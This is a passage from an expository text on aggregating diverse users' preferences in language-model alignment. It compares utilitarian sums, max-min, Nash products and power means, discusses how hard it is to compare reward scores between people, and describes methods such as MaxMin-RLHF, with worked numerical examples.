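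Harsanyi's weighted sum depends mainly on the premise that social preferences also follow expected utility. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) compares his result with a family of theorems, originating with the economist Gérard Debreu, that allow utilities to be transformed by an increasing, possibly nonlinear function before they are added. If that function is the logarithm, adding the transformed utilities is equivalent to multiplying the original ones. Harsanyi's premises rule out this product rule. They also rule out the max-min choice in the example, which ranks "always a" and "always b" equally, at zero, but ranks a lottery between them higher. Under expected utility, the lottery's value is an average of the two options' values, so it must equal them when they are equal.

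*Measure of Morality* (2025), a mathematical treatment of egalitarian ethics, derives expected utility for individuals from axioms but assumes it for society. The economist Peter Diamond had criticized this assumption in 1967. If two patients need a kidney equally, it makes no difference socially who gets it, so expected utility implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first patient. Diamond thought the coin toss was fairer because it gives both patients a chance. Harsanyi replied that the rules of rational choice apply to social decisions too. Anyone who finds the coin toss fairer has a reason to prefer welfare functions that reward equal chances, including the minimum and the product of expected rewards.

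The theorem also requires everyone to share the same beliefs, which is easy to miss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticizes aggregate preferences as a target for AI, points out this requirement and notes that researchers often cite the theorem. Suppose two business partners both like a contract that pays one if sales rise and the other if sales fall, because each is sure of winning. They agree on the contract only because they disagree about whether sales will rise. Their agreement gives a third party little reason to favor the contract, so the premise that social preferences should follow unanimous ones is much less appealing when beliefs differ.

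Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, questioned whether the theorem is about utilitarianism. Its utilities are numbers that represent people's choices among lotteries, and the premises do not make them measures of well-being. Personalized reward scores are even further removed, because developers fit them to choices between definite responses and do not ask users whether they would accept, say, a one-in-four chance of their favorite. Applying the theorem to these scores therefore requires the extra assumption that average reward predicts how users would rank lotteries. Ordinary reward training already relies on a similar assumption when it averages reward over the policy's responses.

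The theorem also doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Doubling one group's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight, and *Policy Aggregation* (2024) strongly favors rules that such rescaling doesn't affect. In the example, the sum picks a when group B's weight is less than three times group A's, and b when it is more. At exactly three times, every value of $p$ ties, so no choice of weights makes the policy that gives each group 0.75 the unique winner. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) makes this criticism of weighted sums in general, saying they rule out policies that favor the worst-served objective.

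The word "utilitarian" sometimes refers to a different calculation. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) adds up people's choice probabilities rather than their utilities, so the planner's choice probabilities are a weighted average of individuals' probabilities. If group A always chooses a and group B always chooses b, equal weights give $p=1/2$, whereas the ordinary sum gives $p=1$. Developers could apply this to language models by averaging users' personal policies, but they would lose the information about how strongly users hold their preferences, which made the sum attractive.

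### Priority for the worst-off

The sum does not depend on how rewards are distributed. Group B gets nothing in the example because its members gain less from their favorite response than group A's members do from theirs. Sen used a similar case against utilitarianism. A disabled person may get less satisfaction from each extra dollar than someone else does, so maximizing total satisfaction can mean giving the disabled person less money. In 1973 he proposed an axiom that requires the opposite. If one person would be worse off than another whenever they had the same income, a fair division gives the worse-off person more.

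The max-min rule from the earlier grouping example, also called egalitarian, can be written as

$$\max_\pi \; \min_i V_i(\pi).$$

Maximizing only the minimum can miss opportunities to help the other groups. It treats a policy that gives three groups 0.4 each as equal to one that gives them 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Leximin fixes this by comparing the worst-off group first, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on, so it picks the second policy. In the example with responses a and b, leximin also chooses $p=1/4$, since no other policy reaches a minimum of 0.75.

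John Rawls is the philosopher most closely associated with this priority. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off. His principle applied to basic institutions and to goods such as income and opportunity, once everyone had equal basic liberties. Machine learning papers that call max-min training "Rawlsian" apply the same formula to people's satisfaction with a model's responses, which is a much narrower concern.

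Harsanyi drew the opposite conclusion from the same thought experiment. Someone with an equal chance of belonging to group A or group B would expect 1.5 from always receiving a, but only 0.75 from the max-min policy. He thought it irrational to plan only for the worst case, since a person who did so would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. Rawls denied that people behind the veil of ignorance have any probabilities to calculate with. This part of Rawls's argument is weaker here, because a provider usually knows roughly how many users belong to each group. The provider can still think that a poorly served group has a stronger claim to improvement.

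Max-min and leximin favor the worst-off person even when that person gains very little and many others lose much more. Suppose one policy gives one person 0.50 and 1,000 others 0.90, while another gives the first person 0.51 and everyone else 0.52. Both rules choose the second policy, so 1,000 people lose 0.38 each to give one person 0.01. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone choosing between two responses whose scores differ by 0.01 picks the better one 50.25 percent of the time, so the person who benefits would hardly notice. A gain this small could also easily be an error in their reward model.

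Giving the worst-off unlimited priority seems hard to defend in cases like this. A provider could instead give them extra but finite weight, or maximize the sum subject to bounds on how much any person or group can be harmed, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* does.

### Nash's product and its baseline

John Nash came to the product by a different route. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he considered two people who can both gain from an agreement, each with a fallback if they fail to agree. He looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

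- No other available deal is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Changing the zero point or the unit of one person's utility doesn't change the deal.
- Removing options that nobody chose doesn't change the deal.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to maximize the product of the two gains over the fallback utilities $d_1$ and $d_2$:

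$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2).$$

In the example, with both fallbacks at zero, the conditions give the answer even without the product formula. Divide all of group A's rewards by three, which the condition on units allows. Response a is now worth 1 to group A and 0 to group B, and response b is worth the reverse. The groups' positions are interchangeable, so they must gain equally on this new scale, and the only efficient way to do that is $p=1/2$. (The condition about removing options matters for less symmetrical problems.)

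Nash welfare is the product of everyone's gains. It responds to proportional changes, so halving one person's gain cancels out doubling another's. That makes it a reasonable compromise between the sum and the minimum, and it doesn't need a common unit of reward. But it ignores how strongly people feel relative to one another. If response a does three times as much good for group A as response b does for group B, Nash's rule doesn't use that information.

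Nash's rule does need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Suppose the fallback is a useless reply that both groups score at −1 rather than 0. The product becomes $(3p+1)(2-p)$, and its maximum moves from $p=1/2$ to $p=5/6$. If both groups score the fallback at −1.5 or lower, Nash's rule always gives $a$, as the sum does. A fallback that is terrible for everyone makes both gains large, so the differences between them matter much less in proportion.

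The reference policy is another natural baseline, since it describes what users would get without the new training, but it preserves whatever imbalance the model had before reward training. If the reference policy gives a 90 percent of the time, group A's fallback is 2.7 and group B's is 0.1. Any change in $p$ puts one of the groups below its fallback, so the only acceptable agreement is to keep the reference policy, which favors group A. Protecting a group's fallback makes sense in bargaining, where someone with a good fallback can walk away, but users of a chatbot have not bargained over its reference policy and have no obvious reason to accept it as fair.

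### One formula with an adjustable exponent

The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family. For positive expected rewards $v_1, \ldots, v_M$, the power mean with exponent $\alpha$ is

$$W_\alpha(v) = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} v_i^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \le 1,\ \alpha \ne 0.$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks policies the same way as the product. This is because $v^\alpha$ is close to $1+\alpha\log v$ when $\alpha$ is small, so the average of these terms is about 1 plus $\alpha$ times the average logarithm. Raising that to the power $1/\alpha$ gives, in the limit, the exponential of the average logarithm, which is the geometric mean. As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, the smallest reward dominates and the formula approaches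 the minimum.

In the example, the best policy for any $\alpha$ below 1 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+3^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}}.$$

The table shows how the choice changes. Its second column gives the weight on a small gain for a person with half another's reward, relative to the same gain for that other person.

| Exponent | Weight at half the reward | $p$ | Group A expects | Group B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
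| 1 (sum) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 (product) | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| −∞ (minimum) | unlimited | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Using the second column is probably the best way to choose an exponent. Few people have opinions about whether $\alpha$ should be 0 or −1, but most can discuss whether a small gain for a badly served group should count twice or four times as much as the same gain for a group with twice the reward.

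Zhong and colleagues take the family from a standard result in welfare economics, which derives it from six axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** raising one person's reward while the others stay the same raises welfare.
- **Symmetry:** swapping two people's rewards changes nothing.
- **Continuity:** small changes in rewards never make welfare jump.
- **Independence of unconcerned agents:** people who get the same reward under two policies don't affect how those policies rank.
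- **Independence of common scale:** multiplying everyone's rewards by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.
- **The Pigou–Dalton principle:** moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, never lowers welfare.

Pigou–Dalton limits $\alpha$ to at most 1, since higher exponents favor unequal rewards. The minimum belongs to the family only as a limit because it violates monotonicity, as it doesn't rise when someone above the bottom gains. Leximin satisfies monotonicity but violates continuity, since a tiny difference at the bottom can override everything else. Symmetry requires equal weights, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge is a normative choice. Someone who accepts all six axioms still has to choose the exponent, and in the example the result ranges from $p=1$ to $p=1/4$ depending on that choice.

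### Putting the formulas into training

Two papers from 2024 brought these welfare functions into RLHF. Park and colleagues, whose clustering method came up earlier, also proposed a family of rules for combining personalized rewards. Their six axioms are the ones above with a single replacement. Instead of independence of common scale, they require translation independence, which means that adding the same number to everyone's rewards doesn't change the ranking. This leads to exponentials in place of powers:

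$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\ldots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right), \qquad \alpha \ne 0.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the rule is the average. It approaches the minimum as $\alpha \to -\infty$ and the maximum as $\alpha \to \infty$. Unlike power means, it works with negative scores, which reward models often produce. But the formula also allows positive $\alpha$, which violates the Pigou–Dalton principle. With $\alpha=1$, rewards of 3 and 0 combine to about 2.36, while an equal split gives 1.5.

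A larger limitation is that Park and colleagues combine the scores of each response before training the policy on the result. In the example, response a has scores of 3 and 0, and response b has scores of 0 and 1. Every finite $\alpha$ ranks response a above b, because both have a worst score of 0 and a's better score is larger. Without a KL penalty, the policy then always gives response a. At the minimum, both responses score 0, so every value of $p$ ties. The compromise at $p=1/4$ is therefore never the unique best policy, however much priority the developer gives to the worst-off. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them.

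Zhong and colleagues studied training under the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian objectives. Their method estimates each party's reward with a low-rank model much like the one in *LoRe*. It then calculates a range of plausible rewards for each party and chooses the policy whose welfare is highest when each party's reward takes its least favorable plausible value. This keeps the policy from favoring responses whose estimated rewards are high only because there is little data about them.

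For all three objectives, they prove that the learned policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons per party, $M$ the number of parties, $d$ the number of features describing a response, and $r$ the number of shared directions along which tastes vary. $C^*$ is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy's responses poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and having more parties helps because they share the work of learning the common directions.

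The guarantee requires strong assumptions. Choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and rewards must be linear in features that the developer already knows. The parties' tastes must vary enough to reveal all the shared directions, and the comparisons must cover enough kinds of response. The guarantee is also only relative to deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt, and the best of these could be much worse than the best randomized policy.

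In a later version of the paper, retitled *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong and colleagues changed how they calculate Nash welfare. The first version multiplied the parties' rewards for each prompt and then averaged the products over prompts. The revision averages each party's reward over prompts and then multiplies the averages. A deterministic policy can therefore offset a group's loss on one prompt with a gain on another, for example by answering half of a set of similar questions with a and half with b. Under the first version, each of those answers would have had a product of zero.

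The revision also changed the baseline. The first version measured each party's gain from that party's worst possible response to the prompt, so shifting or rescaling one party's scores didn't affect the result. But a language model can produce endless gibberish, so the worst response depends on how much bad text the developer includes in the calculation. The revision instead adds the same constant to everyone's rewards, large enough to keep them positive, and Zhong and colleagues note that a different constant may change the winning policy. In the example, if the constant is 1.5 or more, maximizing the product selects the same policy as maximizing the sum, even though the developer still calls the objective Nash welfare.

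The experiments are simulations with 24 parties, three prompts and nine responses, and they don't use a language model. The method came closer to the best Nash welfare than two pooled reward models did, including one that gave every party equal weight. The pooled models' shortfall remained as data increased. The policy trained on the product also did better than pooling on both the sum and the minimum. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes a similar pattern in earlier language-model experiments, where Nash, utilitarian and Rawlsian welfare all improved on a model that left out individual preferences. Much of the practical benefit may come from keeping people's rewards separate.

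Xiong and Singh write that the method of Zhong and colleagues takes a lot of compute and requires retraining whenever the welfare function changes. Weighted sums take less compute because developers can blend separately trained policies on demand. If each $\pi_i$ is the best policy for one reward under the same KL penalty, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one, the best policy for the weighted sum is proportional to $\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}$. This shortcut doesn't work for the minimum or the product.

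Their solution reaches the other objectives through a series of weighted sums. The developer sets a target, such as 0.75 for both groups, and repeatedly shifts weight toward whichever group is below it. In the example, a simplified version starts with a, which gives (3, 0). Group B is below the target, so the next weighted sum counts only group B, and b maximizes it. The average over the two rounds is (1.5, 0.5). Group B is still below the target, so the procedure selects b twice more, and the average reaches (0.75, 0.75). Mixing the four rounds equally gives the max-min policy, which chooses a one quarter of the time.

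## Comparing one person's reward score with another's

The results for groups A and B are based on the assumption that a point of reward means the same in both groups. A developer can't check this from comparison data. A personalized reward model predicts a person's choices from the gaps between the scores it assigns for that person, and many sets of scores give the same predictions.

### What a person's choices leave open

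The zero point of each person's scores is arbitrary, because adding a constant to all the scores on a prompt does not change the predicted choices. Suppose one user's model scores two answers at 5 and 4, and another user's model scores them at 1 and 0. Both models predict that their user will pick the first answer 73 percent of the time. The first user's higher scores are not evidence that this user is better served than the other.

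The unit looks more secure, because a gap of 1 always means 73 percent. But the formula fixes the unit only by assuming that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise. Without that assumption, the model for person $i$ is

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\eta_i\,[u_i(x,y_1) - u_i(x,y_2)]\big),$$

where $u_i$ is how much the person values each response and $\eta_i$ is how consistently they choose. Fitting the usual reward model recovers only the product $\eta_i u_i$.

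Suppose two annotators would benefit equally from getting their preferred response, so each has a true gap of 1. One reads carefully, with $\eta = 2$, and picks the preferred response 88 percent of the time. The other is tired or reading in a second language, with $\eta = 1$, and picks it 73 percent of the time. Their fitted gaps are 2 and 1, so the careful annotator counts twice as much when the scores are summed. More comparisons won't correct this, since both models already predict their annotators' choices accurately.

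Users who choose consistently do not necessarily feel strongly. Aouad and colleagues describe users whose choices hardly vary as those who care most strongly or have the most informed opinion, but a very patient user with a mild preference could make the same choices.

The unit is least reliable for people whose choices are always consistent. If someone picks the more detailed answer in all ten of their comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted gap between the scores of more and less detailed answers grows, so no finite gap fits best. Developers usually add a penalty for large scores, and the strength of the penalty then determines the gap. If the penalty is half the squared gap, the fitted gap is about 1.6. A penalty one tenth as strong gives a gap of about 3.4, which roughly doubles this person's influence on the sum even though their choices are the same.

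### What each welfare function needs

Amartya Sen set out the standard framework for this problem in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He asked which changes to people's utility numbers make no real difference, and required a social ranking to stay the same under those changes. The table applies this test to the earlier example, where response a is worth 3 to group A and 0 to group B, and response b is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. It gives the best probability $p$ of producing response a.

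| Change to the rewards | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Divide A's by 3 | any $p$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Add 2 to A's | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Add 2 to both groups' | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

Every row fits the same choices, but dividing A's rewards by 3 requires assuming that A's members answer three times as consistently as in the usual formula.

Different people's rewards must be in comparable units before they are summed. Adding 2 to A's rewards raises the total by 2 under every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Dividing A's rewards by 3 reduces the weight of A's gains relative to B's losses, and the two responses then tie.

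The max-min rule requires reward levels that are comparable between groups, because it depends on which group is worse off. If A's rewards rise by 2, group A appears better off than B under every policy, so the rule always produces b. Adding 2 to both groups' rewards has no effect, because it preserves their relative positions.

The product doesn't require comparable units, but it does require a meaningful zero. Nash's original rule measures each person's rewards from the fallback. Adding 2 to all of A's rewards would also raise A's fallback by 2, so the shift would cancel out. The product's result moves to 1/6 in the table because that calculation keeps the fallback at zero.

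Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved a kind of converse in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977). They assumed that everyone counts equally, that a policy ranks higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that the ranking of two policies depends only on people's utilities under those two. If units of utility are comparable between people but each person's zero is arbitrary, the only rule that meets these assumptions is to rank policies by the sum of utilities.

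A two-person case shows why. One policy gives the two people utilities of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 2. Since the zero point of each person's scale is arbitrary, we can subtract 1 from all of the first person's utilities. The policies now give (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are mirror images, so they must tie if both people count equally. The original policies must then tie too. The same argument shows that any two policies with equal sums tie, and it follows that a larger sum always wins.

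If only levels are comparable, the corresponding result leads to leximin, which compares the worst-off first. This result also requires that people unaffected by a choice don't influence it, and it needs a mild equity condition to exclude the opposite rule, which gives priority to the best-off. A developer therefore can't choose a welfare function separately from the scale of the scores.

Max-min training of a language model requires both comparable levels and meaningful gaps within each person's scores, because a policy is a lottery over responses. Squaring everyone's rewards in the example preserves every judgment about who is better off with which response. But A's expected reward becomes $9p$ while B's remains $1-p$, so the max-min choice of $p$ falls from 1/4 to 1/10. When the levels are comparable and the gaps are meaningful, the units are comparable across people too.

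### Normalizing the scores

Developers usually deal with the missing information by putting everyone's scores on a standard scale. Each way of standardizing amounts to an assumption about people.

**Rescaling each person's scores to range from 0 to 1** treats the difference between the best and worst response as equally important to everyone. In the example, this divides A's rewards by 3, so the summed rewards tie. The assumption is reasonable when people have similar stakes, but someone with a nut allergy has more at stake in a recipe than someone who dislikes the taste of nuts.

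Adding a response that nobody would choose can also affect the result. Suppose the developer adds a response c that A scores at −3 and B scores at 0. The raw scores for a and b stay the same, but A's rescaled scores for a, b and c are now 1, 0.5 and 0, while B's are 0, 1 and 0. Response b wins with a total of 1.5 to a's 1.

Earlier work on voting also used a "unit-sum" assumption, which makes each person's utilities for all the options add up to one. Someone who likes only one response can give it 1, while someone who likes five equally can give each only 0.2. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, that utilities lie between 0 and 1. A person's utilities don't have to reach either end of that range, so people can have different stakes. The paper still assumes the same noise level for everyone.

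**Equal variance.** Subtracting each person's average score and dividing by the standard deviation assumes that everyone's feelings vary equally over typical responses. If two responses are equally common, one user's score gap of 0.1 and another's gap of 3 both become 2. The user with the smaller gap picks their favorite only 52 percent of the time, so the developer may be amplifying an error in that user's reward model.

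Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare objections much more weight than range scaling does. Suppose someone is indifferent among 99 responses in 100 and dislikes the other one. Dividing by the standard deviation puts that response about 10 units below the rest, whatever the original gap, while range scaling puts it 1 unit below. The extra weight would be appropriate if the response reveals a home address, but much less so if it only uses a font the person dislikes.

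Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, make a related assumption. They describe each person by a vector of weights on features of a response, and scale every vector to the same length. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, everyone's scores then have the same variance across responses.

**Gain over the reference policy.** Subtracting each person's average reward under the reference policy from their scores sets the zero point of each person's scale but not its unit. This treats everyone as equally well off before training. In the example, maximizing the smallest gain always keeps the reference policy, as Nash's rule did with the same baseline.

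DPO can introduce a similar baseline without the developer choosing one. A policy trained with DPO for one group implies a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, that differs from the group's original reward by $\beta\log Z$, which varies between groups. If $\beta=1$ and the reference policy produces a and b equally often, using these implied rewards moves the max-min choice from 1/4 to 0.68.

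In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) measure each group's regret, which is how far it falls short of what its own ideal policy would give it. They then train a policy to minimize the largest regret. In tests with simulated respondents based on opinion surveys in four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 under ordinary DPO.

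Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't change its regret, but changing their unit does. Ignoring the KL penalty, group A's regret in the example is $3-3p$ and group B's is $p$, so the rule chooses $p=3/4$, whereas the max-min rule chose $p=1/4$. Group A does better under the regret rule because it has more to lose on the measured scale. If the developer divides group A's rewards by 3, the choice moves to $p=1/2$.

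*LoRe* requires each user's weights to add up to one, so everyone has the same total weight to divide among the reward components. This also limits how strong any user's preference can appear. In the earlier example of detail and brevity, the largest possible gap between the long and short answers is 2.5, so the model can't predict that a user will pick either one more than 92 percent of the time.

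*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used the same constraint in a study where people compared outcomes of heart-allocation policies, answering about 40 questions each. The method represents each person by weights on goals such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and better survival after a transplant. Multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which outcome they prefer, so the researchers can choose the scale.

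They also use weights whose squares add up to one, and describe this scale as equivalent to weights that add up to one. That is true for one person's preferences, but averaging several people's weights can give different results on the two scales. Suppose one participant cares only about the first of four goals, and another cares equally about all four. After averaging, the first goal gets 62.5 percent of the total weight if each person's weights add up to one, but 50 percent if the squares of their weights do.

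Zilberstein and colleagues report that the current American allocation policy achieves 66 percent of the best possible result on their combined utility function, and that their own policy achieves 95 percent. This is a large improvement toward the goals the participants chose. But the researchers measured both policies with the combined function, so the figures can't show whether that function weighed the participants fairly against one another.

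More choice data of the same kind can't settle which normalization is right. It is often more useful to check how wrong the scale would have to be to change the decision. In the example, the sum picks a as long as one of A's points is worth more than a third of one of B's. If the developer is confident of that, the exact exchange rate doesn't matter. Sen proposed this approach in 1970 and called it partial comparability. If plausible exchange rates give different winners, the developer should say so when explaining the choice.

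### What one or two comparisons can reveal

The discussion so far has assumed that each person or group has its own reward model. Many preference datasets either don't record who made each comparison or contain only one comparison from each person. Developers can't recover from such data how tastes vary across the population, which is a more basic problem than comparing reward scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous choices may not determine even the average reward. Suppose half of users value response y at 4 points more than response z, and the other half value it at 1 point less. The average gap is 1.5 points, and response y wins 63 percent of comparisons. It would win just as often if every user valued it at only 0.51 points more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses this kind of ambiguity to show that standard RLHF and DPO can't reliably find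 the policy with the highest average reward. If they could, a developer could recover the average reward from the policy's probabilities.

The worst case is a population that splits evenly between exactly opposite tastes. If half the users have a gap of $t$ on some pair and the others have a gap of $-t$, the response wins

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-t) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

of its comparisons. This holds for every pair and every value of $t$, including zero. Chidambaram and colleagues use this case to prove that one comparison per person can't identify the distribution of tastes, however many people take part. Recording names doesn't help, because nobody answers a second question that a developer could compare with the first.

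Asking each person the same question twice shows whether their answers are consistent. If $t=3$ and the noise is independent each time, about 91 percent of people in the divided population give the same answer both times, compared with 50 percent in the indifferent population. In practice, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, so a closely related second question is a better test.

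Ge and colleagues prove that, under strong conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of tastes. Utilities must be linear in known features, every person's weight vector must have the same length, and the developer must be able to find pairs of responses that differ in any desired combination of features. The result also assumes an unlimited population.

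Under the same conditions, they show that one comparison per person is enough to identify the average list of weights, and therefore the response with the highest average utility. For each comparison, they subtract the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. If the comparisons point in random directions, these differences average to an arrow pointing in the direction of that person's weights. Every person's arrow has the same length, so averaging over people gives the average weights. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because choices alone don't show how strong each person's preferences are, and the equal-length assumption fixes that strength.

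One comparison per person still isn't enough to estimate how far people's utilities spread around the average, which matters to a developer who wants to avoid divisive responses. Two are enough, and the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Finer details of the distribution require many more people. If each person makes three comparisons, the proven bound on the number of people needed to estimate how lopsided the distribution is grows with the square of the number of features. With only two comparisons each, it grows with about the eleventh power, so doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by about 2,000. These are upper bounds, and better methods may need fewer people, but the full result is still far from practical.

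Knowing the entire distribution of tastes also isn't enough to determine who is better off. Adding the same vector to every response's features leaves the differences between responses unchanged, but it shifts people's utilities by different amounts because people weight the features differently. Utility levels therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point for the features. Ge and colleagues can approximate Nash welfare only by assuming that everyone's utilities are positive and lie within a known range.

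### Choices among three, graded answers and response times

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking each person to pick the best of three responses. Suppose half the population scores three responses at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half scores them at −3, 0 and 3. When people compare two responses at a time, each response in a pair wins half the time, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose among all three, only about 5 percent pick the middle response, compared with 33 percent if everyone were indifferent. This difference makes the split detectable even if each person answers only one question.

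The general proof comes from econometrics and assumes that rewards are linear in known features. It also assumes that the responses vary enough in every feature, that people's tastes are unrelated to the questions they receive, and that extreme tastes are sufficiently rare. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result in a different model by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues. They also note that developers often convert rankings of several responses into separate pairs. The extra information is lost if developers don't record which pairs came from the same ranking.

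Three-way choices helped only modestly in the one test designed to require them. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. Their method predicted the choices of the opposite personalities with 58 percent accuracy when trained on three-way choices, and 52 and 55 percent when trained on pairs. Models given each user's personality reached 76 and 77 percent. The types are evidently still hard for a real learning algorithm to find, even when the data contain enough information to identify them in principle.

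Graded answers can also get more information from a single question. Ge and colleagues show that asking each person one question, whether they *strongly* prefer a response, can identify the distribution of tastes for almost any threshold of strength. The proof assumes that everyone uses the same threshold. If some people call any preference strong and others only very strong ones, the same answer can reflect different strengths of preference, and the comparability problem remains.

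Offering "no preference" as an answer can also help, because an indifferent person who has to choose may look like a supporter of one side. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates disagreement caused by lasting differences between people from disagreement that arises because a forced choice hides other answers.

Halpern and colleagues mention response times as a further clue to how strongly people feel. In psychology's drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates evidence until they have enough to decide, and evidence accumulates faster when the preference is stronger. Suppose two people each pick their favorite 88 percent of the time, but one takes four times as long to decide. Their choices alone don't reveal a difference, but under the model, the slower person's preference is half as strong and they require twice as much evidence.

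The time an annotator takes to choose could help distinguish careful annotators from those with strong preferences, but it also depends on reading speed and the length of the responses. The model also expresses the strength of a person's preference relative to the noise in their thinking, so comparing people still requires the assumption that this noise is comparable between them.

### Estimating the average from anonymous choices

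The sign estimator, which Aouad and colleagues proposed to replace pooling, doesn't need a second question. It makes a small change to reward-model training. The usual loss rewards a model for matching the size of each majority, while the sign estimator only counts how often the model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one.

The size of a majority is a misleading guide to the average gap between two options' scores when people differ. An average gap of 2.2 produces a 90 percent majority if everyone has the same gap. If half the users have a gap 5 points above that average and half have one 5 points below it, the majority is only 53 percent. A pooled model estimates a very small gap from that narrow majority. Because its scores have to fit many pairs at once, it gives too much weight to comparisons on which people agree.

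The *direction* of the majority is correct in both cases, and Aouad and colleagues prove that it always is if tastes vary symmetrically around the average. To see why, suppose the average utility gap between two responses is zero. For each user with a gap of $t$, another has a gap of $-t$, and their probabilities of choosing the first response add up to one. Each response therefore wins half the time. Raising everyone's gap in favor of one response raises its win rate, so the response with the higher average utility wins more than half the time.

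The method is claimed to recover only how options rank by average utility. When utilities are linear in features, this ranking gives the direction of the average tastes but not their strength. That is enough to train a policy by RLHF, though the developer must set the strength of the KL penalty. The estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. With the best earlier methods for such general populations, the error shrank far more slowly when there were more features.

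Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real users, without forcing their tastes to be symmetric. They measured the angle between the estimated average tastes and the true ones, where 0 degrees is a perfect match and 90 degrees means no relation. Standard reward training was off by 63 degrees and the sign estimator by 41. The estimator also compared well with methods that tracked each user's choices.

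This is a substantial gain for such a simple change, though 41 degrees is still a large error. The method also makes the usual assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so its target average gives extra weight to consistent choosers, as a sum of personalized reward scores does.

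## Training one policy for the worst-off group: MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training method for developers who accept that scores are comparable between groups and want to put the worst-off group first. The method sorts users into groups, fits a reward model to each group, and trains a single policy to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups. Later papers often compare their own methods with this one.

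### The training steps

The developer chooses the number of groups in advance and gives each one a starting reward model. Training then has four steps:

1. Assign every user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's choices.
2. Refit each group's reward model to its current members' comparisons. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the groups settle.
3. Estimate each group's expected reward under the current policy, and pick the group with the lowest.
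4. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

Step 1 assigns each user entirely to one group. Suppose a user has made three comparisons. The first group's model gives their choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second group's model gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.336 and 0.324. Although these are nearly equal, the user joins the first group, and their comparisons have no effect on the second group's reward model. If most users have made only a few comparisons, many may end up in the wrong group.

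The earlier example with responses a and b shows how steps 3 and 4 work. Response a is worth 3 to group A and nothing to group B, while b is worth 1 to B and nothing to A. If the policy initially gives each response half the time, A expects 1.5 and B expects 0.5. The first update therefore favors B and lowers $p$, the probability of a. Once $p$ falls below 1/4, A has the lower expected reward, and the next update raises $p$ again. If the updates are small, the policy eventually hovers around $p=1/4$. Chakraborty and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

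A group's expected reward is an average over prompts as well as members, so the method can give a group poor medical answers if high rewards on other prompts, such as requests for recipes, offset them.

### The "impossibility" theorem

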